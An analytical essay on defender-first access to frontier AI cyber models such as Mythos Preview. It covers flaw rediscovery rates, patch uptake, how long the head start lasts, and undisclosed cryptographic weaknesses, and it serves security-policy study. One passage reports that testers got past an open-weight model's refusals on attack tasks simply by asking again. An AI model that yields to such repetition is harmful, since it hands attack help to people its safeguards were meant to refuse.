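Suppose attackers would find 300 flaws. Defenders find 180 of them (60 per cent) first, and makers fix half of those, or 90. Users have patched 80 per cent of installations, so the average installation has 72 of the 90 fixes, and attackers can still use the other 228 flaws against it.

The shares multiply because each stage can only work on what the previous one passes along. A flaw has to be reported before anyone can write a patch, and the patch has to exist before anyone can install it. Shares of 60, 50 and 80 per cent therefore combine to only 24 per cent, and if any share is zero, there is no benefit.

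| Change to the illustration | *o* | *r* | *u* | Flaws closed | Flaws still usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 72 | 228 |
| Users install every patch | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 90 | 210 |
| Defenders find every flaw | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 120 | 180 |
| Makers fix every reported flaw | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 144 | 156 |
| Makers fix and users install everything | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 180 | 120 |

The smallest share limits the benefit most, and here that is *r*, the half of reports that makers fix. A perfect search, which might require a far better model, would close 48 more flaws than the original case. Getting makers to fix everything already reported to them would close 72 more, with no improvement in the model. If makers were already fixing 95 per cent of reports, though, most of the remaining gain would have to come from better searching. A developer deciding how to spend money on the programme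 would therefore want to know what share of reports makers fix.

An average installation rate can hide large differences between organisations. An organisation that installs every patch faces 210 usable flaws, and one that installs none faces all 300. If four-fifths of organisations install every patch and one-fifth install none, the average is again 228, but the organisations that install none have gained nothing.

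Time affects the formula mainly through *u*, because users go on installing a patch for months after its release. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models the share of systems patched after *t* days as 1 − e^(−*t*/144), so half of systems have the patch after about 100 days and *u* reaches 0.8 after about 232. If attackers get an equal model only 30 days after the patches come out, *u* is about 0.19 and they can use 283 of their 300 flaws instead of 228, even though the defenders' search was just as good in both cases.

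### What the illustration leaves out

Attackers can read a patch to learn about a flaw they would otherwise have missed, and the formula leaves out the harm this does to organisations that don't install the patch. Suppose the software contains 500 flaws and defenders find 300 of them, 180 that attackers would have found and 120 that they wouldn't. If makers fix half of the 120 as well, their patches reveal 60 more flaws. An organisation that installs nothing then faces 360 usable flaws, compared with 300 if the defenders had never started. The average across organisations rises from 228 to 240. Early access still helps overall in this example, but it leaves the organisations that are slowest to patch worse off.

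The formula also counts all flaws alike, though they differ in severity. Suppose 30 of the 300 would let an attacker take over a machine, while the rest could only crash a program. Defenders find 18 of the 30. If makers fix those 18 first, about 16 of the dangerous flaws remain usable on an average installation. If they spend all their effort on the minor flaws, all 30 remain usable. The total number of usable flaws is 228 either way. Attackers are also selective. Chauvin notes that about 4,000 flaws were rated "critical" in 2025, while CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added only about 240 to its catalogue of flaws known to be under attack. Chauvin expects that gap to disappear as AI makes exploits easy to write, which would make a raw count a better guide to danger than it has been.

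The starting figure of 300 also overstates the policy's benefit, because it is based on the assumption that defenders would find nothing without a head start. If the developer released the model to everyone, defenders would use it too and might eventually fix the same 72 flaws. The head start would then have prevented only the attacks that would have happened before those fixes. Those attacks could do great damage, but the benefit should be measured by the harm avoided in that interval, which can't be calculated from the number of flaws repaired.

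The formula also omits the cost premise. If defenders outside the programme would have used the model to close 30 equally serious flaws during the same period, the net gain is 42 flaws instead of 72. If they would have closed 80, restricting access has left people worse off, even though every stage inside the programme worked as planned. These numbers are hard to know because they depend on what outside defenders would have done with a model they didn't have.

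*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives a more complete treatment, modeling the welfare effects of what it calls a defender-first window. It builds on earlier work on how long someone who finds a software flaw should wait before publishing it. The danger of waiting in that work is that someone else will find the same flaw, whereas the danger of withholding an AI model is that adversaries will use a substitute. The more easily they can do so, the more the delay affects only defenders.

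Finally, the software in the illustration doesn't change, whereas real programmers keep adding code. If they introduce ten flaws a month that attackers find and defenders miss, the average installation has 298 usable flaws after seven months, almost as many as at the start. Without the early repairs, it would have had 370.

### Less harm in the transition, or a lasting advantage

Those two comparisons correspond to two conclusions that supporters of early access sometimes fail to distinguish. The weak conclusion is that early access reduces harm during the transition, while attackers are getting models of this kind and old software is still full of flaws. The strong conclusion is that it gives defenders a lasting advantage. In the example with new code, only the weak conclusion holds, because 298 is less than 370 but defenders end up in the same position they started in.

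The companies have tended to promise defenders a lasting advantage. Anthropic described a "durable advantage" for defenders in April and a "permanent advantage" in June, and OpenAI wants to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, was even more confident. In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, he calls the defects "finite" and says defenders can "finally find them all".

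The five premises can't establish by themselves that defenders will have a lasting advantage, since the second covers only a limited time. Once attackers have an equal model, defenders can keep an advantage only if they find and repair flaws faster than programmers add them.

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) makes a respectable theoretical case that they could. It models attackers and defenders who search independently for the same limited stock of *N* flaws. If attackers find *A* flaws and defenders find *D*, the defenders will on average have missed *A* × (1 − *D* ÷ *N*) of the flaws the attackers found. This is the formula above with perfect repair, where *o* equals *D* ÷ *N*. When both sides have poor tools, they rarely find the same flaws, so better tools help attackers. When both have excellent tools, defenders find nearly everything and attackers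 have little left. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that growing investment would favour attackers at first and defenders later.

In their model, a flaw counts as dealt with as soon as a defender finds it. Adding repair changes the result a good deal. The next table covers a hypothetical case with 500 flaws and equally good tools on both sides. Its last column uses the repair rates from the earlier illustration. Makers fix half of the flaws that defenders find and users install 80 per cent of the fixes, so repairs close only 40 per cent of the flaws found.

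| Flaws each side finds, out of 500 | Usable flaws with perfect repair | Usable flaws when repairs close 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 48 |
| 250 | 125 | 200 |
| 450 | 45 | 288 |
| 500 | 0 | 300 |

As the tools improve, attackers gain at first and then lose ground if defenders repair every flaw they find, but they only gain if defenders repair 40 per cent. In this version of the model, attackers never start to lose ground unless defenders repair more than half of the flaws they find, and even slightly above half, the shift comes late and is small. Better AI models alone would therefore not be enough for the strong conclusion to hold, however many flaws they found.

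It also matters whether the stock of flaws runs out. Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier methods have found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the code they examined. If so, no later model could find as many old flaws there. He expects defenders to win in the long run after a difficult 2026 and 2027. Lohn and Jackson were less hopeful. In their comparison, a simple automated testing method found almost nothing new after a few months, but people hunting flaws for rewards slowed down so gradually that they would still be finding them after ten years. If AI models search more like the people, they could keep finding flaws that attackers would race to exploit and defenders would race to fix. Chauvin's guess draws on evidence from a far more capable model, but it is still a guess and applies only to code that someone has reviewed.

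Other writers who expect defenders to win in the long run attach conditions. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts a decisive defensive advantage because defenders control their own networks and, with enough investment, could observe everything in them. The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term, and think limits on access would give defenders more time but probably wouldn't last. They think defenders could later gain a structural advantage if they use AI to check and repair their systems continuously. An attacker may be able to buy the same model as a hospital, but will find it harder to get the hospital's view of its own network. Any lasting advantage would come from using that view well, which the hospital could still do long after its head start ended.

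## Whether defenders find the flaws that attackers would find

Early access prevents an attack only if defenders find a flaw that an attacker would otherwise have used. This is the overlap premise, represented by the share *o* in the earlier formula. The overlap depends on how many flaws exist and whether people who search separately tend to find the same ones.

Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws, and defenders and attackers each find 100. If both search at random, defenders will have found about ten of the attackers' 100. If the program had only 200 flaws, they would have found about 50. But if some flaws are much easier to spot than others, or if both sides use the same tool, both sides could find mostly the same 100 in either program. Having many flaws is therefore less of a problem for defenders if attackers search in much the same way.

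Security researchers were arguing about both points long before AI models could find flaws.

### Does searching use up the flaws?

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked in 2004 whether the effort that went into finding and fixing flaws was doing any measurable good. When a company publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw, and many users are slow to install the fix. If the finder keeps quiet instead, there is harm only if an attacker finds the same flaw. Let *p* be the chance of that. Publishing then reduces the harm only if:

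*p* × (harm from secret attacks + harm from attacks after publication) > harm from attacks after publication

For instance, if secret attacks would do a quarter as much harm as attacks after publication, *p* must be above 80 per cent.

Rescorla estimated *p* from how fast searchers seemed to be using up the flaws. He used a public database to study four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. If people were running out of flaws, new reports about each system should have become rarer as it aged, but he found no statistically significant decline for any of them. He also grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, and reports clearly declined only for those from 1999. Even when he pooled 1,391 flaws in a way that exaggerated any decline, people took about two and a half years to find half of them. At that pace, the chance that someone finds a particular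 flaw within a year is roughly one in four. Rescorla thought the data were also consistent with no decline at all, in which case the supply of flaws was practically unlimited and *p* was close to zero.

Rescorla assumed in his estimate that people find flaws in random order. On a mailing list that June, a reader, Thor Lancelot Simon, objected that in his experience the bugs he found were the ones other people were likely to find. Rescorla replied that nobody had studied this enough.

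In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter tested his claim in 2006 on OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They collected 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years and used the project's record of code changes to find when each had entered the software. Of these flaws, 87 were already there when the study period began in 1998. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the data estimated that one was reported about every 20 days at the start and every 42 days at the end, by which time people had found about 68 per cent of the old flaws. The decline was slow, though, and the first half of the discoveries took more than two and a half years.

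Ozment and Schechter attributed the disagreement partly to Rescorla's database, which often didn't list the older versions of a program that had the same flaw. That can't be the whole explanation because, as Rescorla had pointed out, such errors make flaws look younger than they are, which would tend to make it look as if flaws were running out when they weren't. The length of the record probably mattered too. In OpenBSD the decline became statistically significant only after about six years, and two of Rescorla's four systems had been on the market for only about three. But Windows NT and Solaris had almost seven years of data and still showed no decline, so OpenBSD may really have been different because its developers worked so hard at finding flaws.

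Neither study could measure how much effort people put into searching for flaws, and reports can also become rarer because people lose interest. Still, later evidence favours Ozment and Schechter. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added 1,630 flaws from nine years of Firefox. They concluded that both had become safer with age, even though newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

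However, these studies measured the supply of flaws that people could find with the methods they had. Searchers can nearly exhaust that supply while many other flaws remain. The OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic's model found in 2026 was 27 years old, so it was in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and for most of the longer period too.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

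Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years until a Google engineer and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other in 2014. It is hard to tell how common such coincidences are. Once a flaw is public, nobody has much reason to report it again, so researchers can usually count repeat discoveries only between the first report and the patch.

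In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment measured how often people independently found the same flaw. He used Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which sometimes credit several people with one flaw, and checked that they had worked separately by reading their published reports or writing to them. Of the 182 flaws with a named finder, 14 (7.7 per cent) had two or three independent finders. He thought that similar tools were an obvious cause, and that fashion was another, because when someone discovers a new type of flaw or a promising new place to look, others follow. For example, researchers published 22 flaws in image-handling software in three months of 2004.

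*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, gives a lower estimate. According to Herr, Ablon and colleagues, in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, the data came from a private research group whose work served as a proxy for a state's. The group had 207 zero-days from 2002 to 2016, with exploits for them. In an average year, other people found and disclosed 5.7 per cent of them, and the average zero-day lasted 6.9 years. Ablon suggested this might be because flaws are so numerous that fixing one gives little protection, or because they are so hard to find that few other people ever will.

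These explanations lead to different expectations about AI. If the flaws are merely hard to find, a powerful model could help defenders find most of them, including the ones attackers would find. If there are far more flaws than anyone can find, the defenders' model and the attackers' model might find largely different ones.

CyberScoop reported that outsiders had found only 40 per cent of RAND's flaws after 14 years. If every flaw had had the same 5.7 per cent chance of being found each year, they would have found about 56 per cent. This suggests that some flaws were fairly easy to find and others very hard, which doesn't fit the idea that people find flaws at random.

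*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used a much larger sample, mostly of flaws that developers had rated high or critical in severity. It counted a rediscovery when two parties reported the same flaw before its details became public.

| Software | Years | Flaws in sample | Reported by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
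| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These shares are probably too low, because the count stops when the patch comes out, which can take as little as a week in an open-source project. Some projects also keep poor records. OpenSSL credits only one of the two finders of Heartbleed, so that flaw isn't among the two rediscoveries in the table. But some of the finders may not have been independent, since a researcher who publishes several flaws in one component draws other researchers to it.

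More than 60 per cent of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the first report. Within three months, a second party had found 9.5 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of the Android flaws, while RAND had put the three-month share below 1 per cent.

Much of the gap comes from which flaws the researchers counted. RAND's came from specialists who wanted working exploits, and about 60 per cent were in closed-source software, where outsiders can't read the code. Herr and colleagues used flaws that people had reported to the makers of open-source software, and these probably include more that are easy to find. Severity probably matters too. Bugcrowd, which helps organisations run reward programmes for finding flaws, gave Herr and colleagues figures showing that people rediscovered 16.9 per cent of its most severe flaws and 28.1 per cent of those in the next category.

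RAND's figure is more relevant to the defender-first argument. It measures how many of the flaws an attacker might hold are also found by other people, whereas most of the people who report flaws to Google or Mozilla are on the defenders' side. Its main weakness is that it counts only flaws that became public, so RAND could not have known if a hostile intelligence agency had found one of the 207 and kept it secret. This hardly matters for the overlap premise, because only a defender's discovery leads to a patch. The evidence from before AI therefore suggests that defenders were finding few of the best attackers' flaws in any one year.

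### Why more searching could help attackers first and defenders later

All these rates date from when searching was slow and depended on scarce experts. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the overlap grows as searching gets cheaper, which is why better tools for both sides help attackers at first and defenders later. If each side finds a share *x* of *N* flaws at random, the number that attackers find and defenders miss is, on average:

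*N* × *x* × (1 − *x*)

If attackers and defenders search a program with ten flaws independently, attackers find on average 0.9 flaws that defenders miss when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, and 0.9 when each finds nine. The number is highest when each side finds half the flaws.

If parties search at random, the chance that a second party finds a given flaw equals the share of all flaws it finds, *x*. If the rates from RAND and from Herr and colleagues, between about 6 and 22 per cent, were a fair guide to *x*, human searchers found well below one half of all flaws. Better tools for everyone would then have helped attackers first. OpenBSD may already have been past one half, if people really had found 68 per cent of its old flaws.

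The model also helps explain why a head start is appealing. Suppose defenders get the better tool first and find nine of the ten flaws while attackers still find only one. Attackers can then use 0.1 flaws on average. When attackers get the same tool and also find nine, they can use 0.9. They never reach the 2.5 they would have had if both sides had improved together. Defenders gain this advantage only if they fix what they find, but they gain it even if both sides end up equally good at finding flaws.

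Simon had objected to the assumption that both sides search at random, and dropping it helps defenders further. If each side again finds five of the ten flaws, but four of the ten are so conspicuous that both sides always notice them, then each side finds only one of the other six. The chance that both find the same one is one in six, so attackers can use about 0.8 flaws on average instead of 2.5.

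In real software, flaws differ in severity and programmers keep adding new ones. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that even security fixes can introduce flaws. The most important complication for AI is that the number of flaws someone can find depends on the tool they use.

Suppose a program has ten flaws that today's model can find and another ten that only next year's model can find. Defenders use today's model to find and fix nine of the first ten. An attacker with the same model is left with at most one flaw. But an attacker with next year's model might find nine of the first ten and five of the second ten, and on average 5.9 of those 14 would still be unpatched. The defenders found 90% of the flaws their own model could find, but on average only about 58% of the flaws this attacker found.

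### What Firefox shows about better models

AI could therefore increase or reduce the overlap. Many attackers and defenders are likely to use the same few models, or models trained on much the same code. Such models may detect the same mistakes, as people using the same testing tool did in Ozment's account. But a model can investigate different possible flaws each time it examines a program, and its users direct it to different parts of the code. An attacker with a newer model may also find flaws that the defenders' model couldn't.

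The clearest evidence for this last possibility comes from Firefox. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox was not a neglected program. At the average rate in Shi and colleagues' data, 271 flaws would be about a year and a half's worth, although Mozilla may have counted them differently.

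If Mozilla had never had Mythos Preview and an attacker had used it to find the same 271 flaws, Mozilla's earlier repairs would have covered at most 27 of the attacker's 298 flaws, or 9 per cent. That maximum assumes that the attacker would also have found every flaw that Opus 4.6 did. Mozilla may have found more flaws with Mythos Preview partly because it searched more code or spent longer on it the second time. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that repairs with one model give poor protection against an attacker with a much better one. For the head start to keep working, defenders would need early access to each new generation of models.

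The jump between the two releases doesn't show whether Firefox is running out of flaws, as its chief technology officer expects. Searching the repaired code again, first with the same model and then with a stronger one, would provide better evidence. If the same model found few flaws but the stronger one found hundreds more, the first search would have exhausted only the flaws that the first model could find. If neither found many, the case that Firefox has a finite number of flaws and that few remain would be much stronger.

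Curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, provides a small example of repeated searching. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Mythos Preview initially produced five findings in curl, and the maintainers confirmed only one as a vulnerability. Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects later produced many more findings. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by November the maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. Further searching therefore found more flaws, but the maintainers had confirmed no serious ones among the reports they had assessed. This is what one would expect if curl is running short of serious flaws, at least of the kind these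 models can find.

Other open-source software still seems to have many flaws. Anthropic's total for its scans rose from 26,153 findings in early September to 37,966 in early November. Many of these are unconfirmed, and the total could be growing because Anthropic is scanning new projects, not finding more in old ones. But there was little sign that the scans as a whole were running out of flaws to find.

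A developer could measure the overlap much more directly by giving two teams the same model and the same code, then counting the flaws that both found. Repeating the test but giving each team a different model would show how much the overlap depended on sharing a model. If two teams each found 100 flaws and had 80 in common, defenders could expect their repairs to cover most of what an attacker with a similar model would find. The result still wouldn't apply to code that defenders had never searched.

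### Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software offers a more indirect measure. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, tracks the ledger. In September he counted two findings marked as duplicates, and by 2 November there were about 1,650. He thinks delay caused the increase, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw. He had already noticed in September that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

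If he is right, rediscovery is now quite common. Duplicates were 4.4 per cent of all Anthropic's findings, but this understates their frequency if nobody can recognise a duplicate until Anthropic has reported it or at least examined it closely. Only 7,349 findings had appeared in the ledger by November, and more than a fifth of those were duplicates. That would be about as high as the rate Herr and colleagues found for Android, the highest of their four.

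The figures are too rough to support much of a conclusion from the comparison. Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in large batches, so the jump may partly reflect record-keeping rather than two months of new discoveries. The "duplicate" label also doesn't show who found the flaw first. It could have been a maintainer, a researcher with a rival model, or Anthropic's own system reporting the same flaw twice. Herr and colleagues had a similar problem with Chrome. The first version of their paper relied on Google's duplicate labels. After discovering that many came from a single automated testing system or from one person who had reported a flaw repeatedly, they checked the records by hand and published a corrected rate.

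The ledger also can't show what attackers have found, since they don't report it. VulnCheck instead checked 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic against its own list of flaws known to be under attack, and found only two on it. Garrity, who is sharply critical of Project Glasswing, infers that the findings are of little use to attackers. The result could equally mean that attackers didn't yet have a model that could find the flaws, or that users installed the patches in time. Attackers exploit only a small fraction of known flaws, so the number was likely to be low whichever explanation is right.

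The duplicates suggest that other people would notice at least some of the flaws Anthropic's models find. This supports the overlap premise, but it also makes delay more dangerous. If other people with good tools are finding the same flaws, an attacker with a similar model could find them too. In November, Anthropic still had about 30,600 findings that it had not made public.

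## How long the head start lasts

Defenders' head start ends when attackers get an equally capable tool from any source, which may happen before or after the developer releases its own model to the public. If the public version has safeguards that work, the head start can continue after release, but it ends if attackers find a reliable way past them. If a rival publishes an equally capable model without safeguards, the head start ends even if the first developer has released nothing.

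In June 2026 Anthropic said it wanted to put Mythos-level abilities on general sale once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, which it thought no developer had yet built. It released Fable 5 a week later, with filters on cybersecurity questions. In the same June announcement, Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Only this forecast concerns the head start. Counting from April, when the first Glasswing partners received Mythos Preview, it implies a head start of roughly 8 to 14 months.

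That may be too generous, because attackers need only one company to release such a model. But a rival's model doesn't help them while the rival restricts it too. On 1 September, less than five months after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI had perhaps caught up by then, but it planned to limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

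### Was Mythos Preview really ahead?

Anthropic gave its forecast without a calculation, but the research group Epoch AI tried to measure the lead independently in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and drew a trend line through models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about as high as the line would reach seven months later, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the line, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. If the trend had continued, a typical leading model would have matched Mythos Preview around November 2026, though the interval runs from July 2026 to May 2027.

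Most of the tests in the index measure how well a model exploits a flaw that somebody else has found. In one, the model receives descriptions of 41 real flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and scores points for each of 16 steps it completes towards running its own code. The result is therefore good evidence of a lead in exploiting flaws, but weak evidence of a lead in finding them.

Some sceptics noticed that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI traced part of this to a mix-up between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger one. Several older tests had also become too easy to show differences between the best models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently and described it as "a step up" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.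 On one of AISI's simulated networks, the stronger version completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever completed it.

It is much less clear whether Mythos Preview was also ahead at finding flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called it "just not true" that the model found flaws better than other models. He also complained that Anthropic was withholding the details behind its figures. One of his readers replied that without those details, Schneier couldn't know the claim was false.

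No public test could settle the matter, because every test of finding flaws in source code had become too easy for the best models. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations had published, and found that the number was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing's usage credits also paid for a lot of searching, and the same money spent on an older model might have found many of the same flaws. The security start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, though this is less impressive if somebody had already pointed those models to the right piece of code. The lead maintainer of curl, which had already used several AI scanners, saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview found more than those scanners had.

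Mozilla made ten times as many Firefox fixes with one Anthropic model as with an earlier one, which is evidence to the contrary, though Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Schneier's flat denial is too strong given this evidence. Epoch AI's conclusion seems about right. Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but so were earlier models, and it was more certainly better at avoiding false alarms and judging severity.

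### If the lead is only in exploiting

If Schneier is right that attackers can already find the same flaws with models anyone can use, defenders have no head start in searching. Attackers would still lack a way to turn their discoveries into working attacks, but they can wait for one. Suppose a criminal group knows of 100 unpatched flaws but can exploit only 10 of them with its current model, and a model equal to Mythos Preview would let it exploit 60. When the group gets that model, the additional 50 flaws all become usable at once, except for any that defenders have fixed in the meantime.

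This would change what early access is for. Defenders could do much of their searching with models already on sale, so there would be less reason to give a chosen few the restricted model for that work. The restricted model would still help them confirm what they had found. But most of the protection would come from keeping it away from attackers, as Bostrom's principle recommends for a tool that builds exploits.

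The lead in exploiting doesn't extend to every flaw, either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users, and GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A published fix shows an attacker where to look for the flaw, so a model some months behind the best was good enough for this work.

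### When anyone can download an equal model

The head start ends most clearly when a developer releases a comparable open-weight model, because the developer can't then monitor users or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open models with the restricted or commercial ones that came before them. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025.

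In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months using its own index. In June, Ee and Kraprayoon had estimated it at about eight months, based on past trends.

| Estimate | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Mythos Preview and many other companies' future models | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | Mythos Preview and the trend in leading models | 7 months ahead (3 to 13) |
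| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier closed models | 4 to 7 months behind |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and earlier closed models | 6 to 7 months behind |

Anyone could download a model equal to Mythos Preview by October or November 2026, six or seven months after April, but only if developers of open models reproduce its jump as quickly as they had reproduced ordinary progress. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether they would. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, and open models merely follow the trend at their usual lag, they would not match it until about May or June 2027.

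In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had already closed the gap. AISI's figures don't support that, because the strongest open model it had tested only matched systems released before Mythos Preview. At list prices, though, one long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. An attacker who can afford many more attempts may not need to match the best model on each one. AISI also found that the open models' safeguards did little to prevent misuse. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

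None of these estimates covers hostile states. A state could train its own model, steal one, or use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Ee and Kraprayoon consider distillation very difficult to stop. Outsiders can't test a model that an intelligence agency keeps secret, so the head start against that agency could end without anyone else knowing.

By August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies were warning that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). That leaves very little time to fix flaws that need years of work.

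### The weaknesses that two laboratories kept secret

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government before the announcement and consulted it about what to publish. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give exact dates of discovery.

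Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key and check each other's identity. Its security depends on mathematical problems that seem too hard to solve. RSA would fail if someone could quickly find the prime factors of a very large number, while elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a different problem. If one of these problems turns out to be easier than people thought, the weakness is in the algorithm rather than in a programmer's code, so patching one program won't fix it. Everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it, which specialists call migration.

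The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They also said the weaknesses did not affect the new quantum-resistant algorithms standardized by NIST, the US standards agency.

Anthropic had been much more open about earlier results. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November the company published a theoretical result about lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) reported that the December discovery was unrelated and concerned algorithms now in use. The two companies set no date for publishing it, although the usual deadline for software flaws is 90 days.

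How long the weakness stays secret depends first on who else could find it. The companies did not say whether they had found the same weakness. If they had, two teams had found it independently within months. Even if they hadn't, two laboratories had models that could do this kind of mathematics, so a third might soon have one. The companies allowed for this, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs".

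The secret can also leak, and several groups already know at least part of it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard about the discovery from the US through classified channels. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying that his company had received a briefing and that people should assume the problem concerned "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography".

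Others tried to work out the secret from official advice. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to migrate faster and listed algorithms to find and remove. Valsorda (2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*) inferred that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed, while RSA and a larger curve might be adequate for now. Hurst (2026, *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*) was less sure, because the NSA had already preferred the same alternatives in earlier guidance. Valsorda may be wrong, but an attacker could test his guess. Even without that guess, an attacker now knows that an AI model has found something and that a search is likely to be worthwhile.

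Secrecy also hurts defenders, because a company that can't replace everything at once doesn't know which algorithm to replace first. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the lack of detail had encouraged rumours that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed. Naming the algorithm but not the method would have helped defenders set priorities, but it would also have shown attackers where to search.

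### Secrecy compared with the time to migrate

Replacing cryptography takes years because it is in so many places. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) lists network protocols, software libraries, hardware, the systems that issue digital certificates, and applications. An organisation first has to find out where it uses the old algorithms, and some of its equipment may not accept updates. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes a vendor's security chief who expects the work to be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff. The US deadlines in the table come from *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

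| Systems | Target for migration | Time from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own | First half of 2027 | Up to 7 months |
| Google's own | 2029 | About 2 to 3 years |
| Highest-priority UK systems | End of 2030 | About 4 years |
| Most important US government systems | 2030 for exchanging keys, 2031 for signatures | About 4 to 5 years |
| All US government systems | 2035 | About 9 years |

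Nobody has published an estimate of how long the secret will last. If other laboratories are 6 to 12 months behind, as Anthropic thought they were with Mythos Preview, one of them could find a weakness between June and December 2027. If they kept to their plans, Anthropic and OpenAI would have finished their own migrations by then, but Google and both governments would not have. Even if the secret lasted three years, until the end of 2029, it would end a year before the British deadline.

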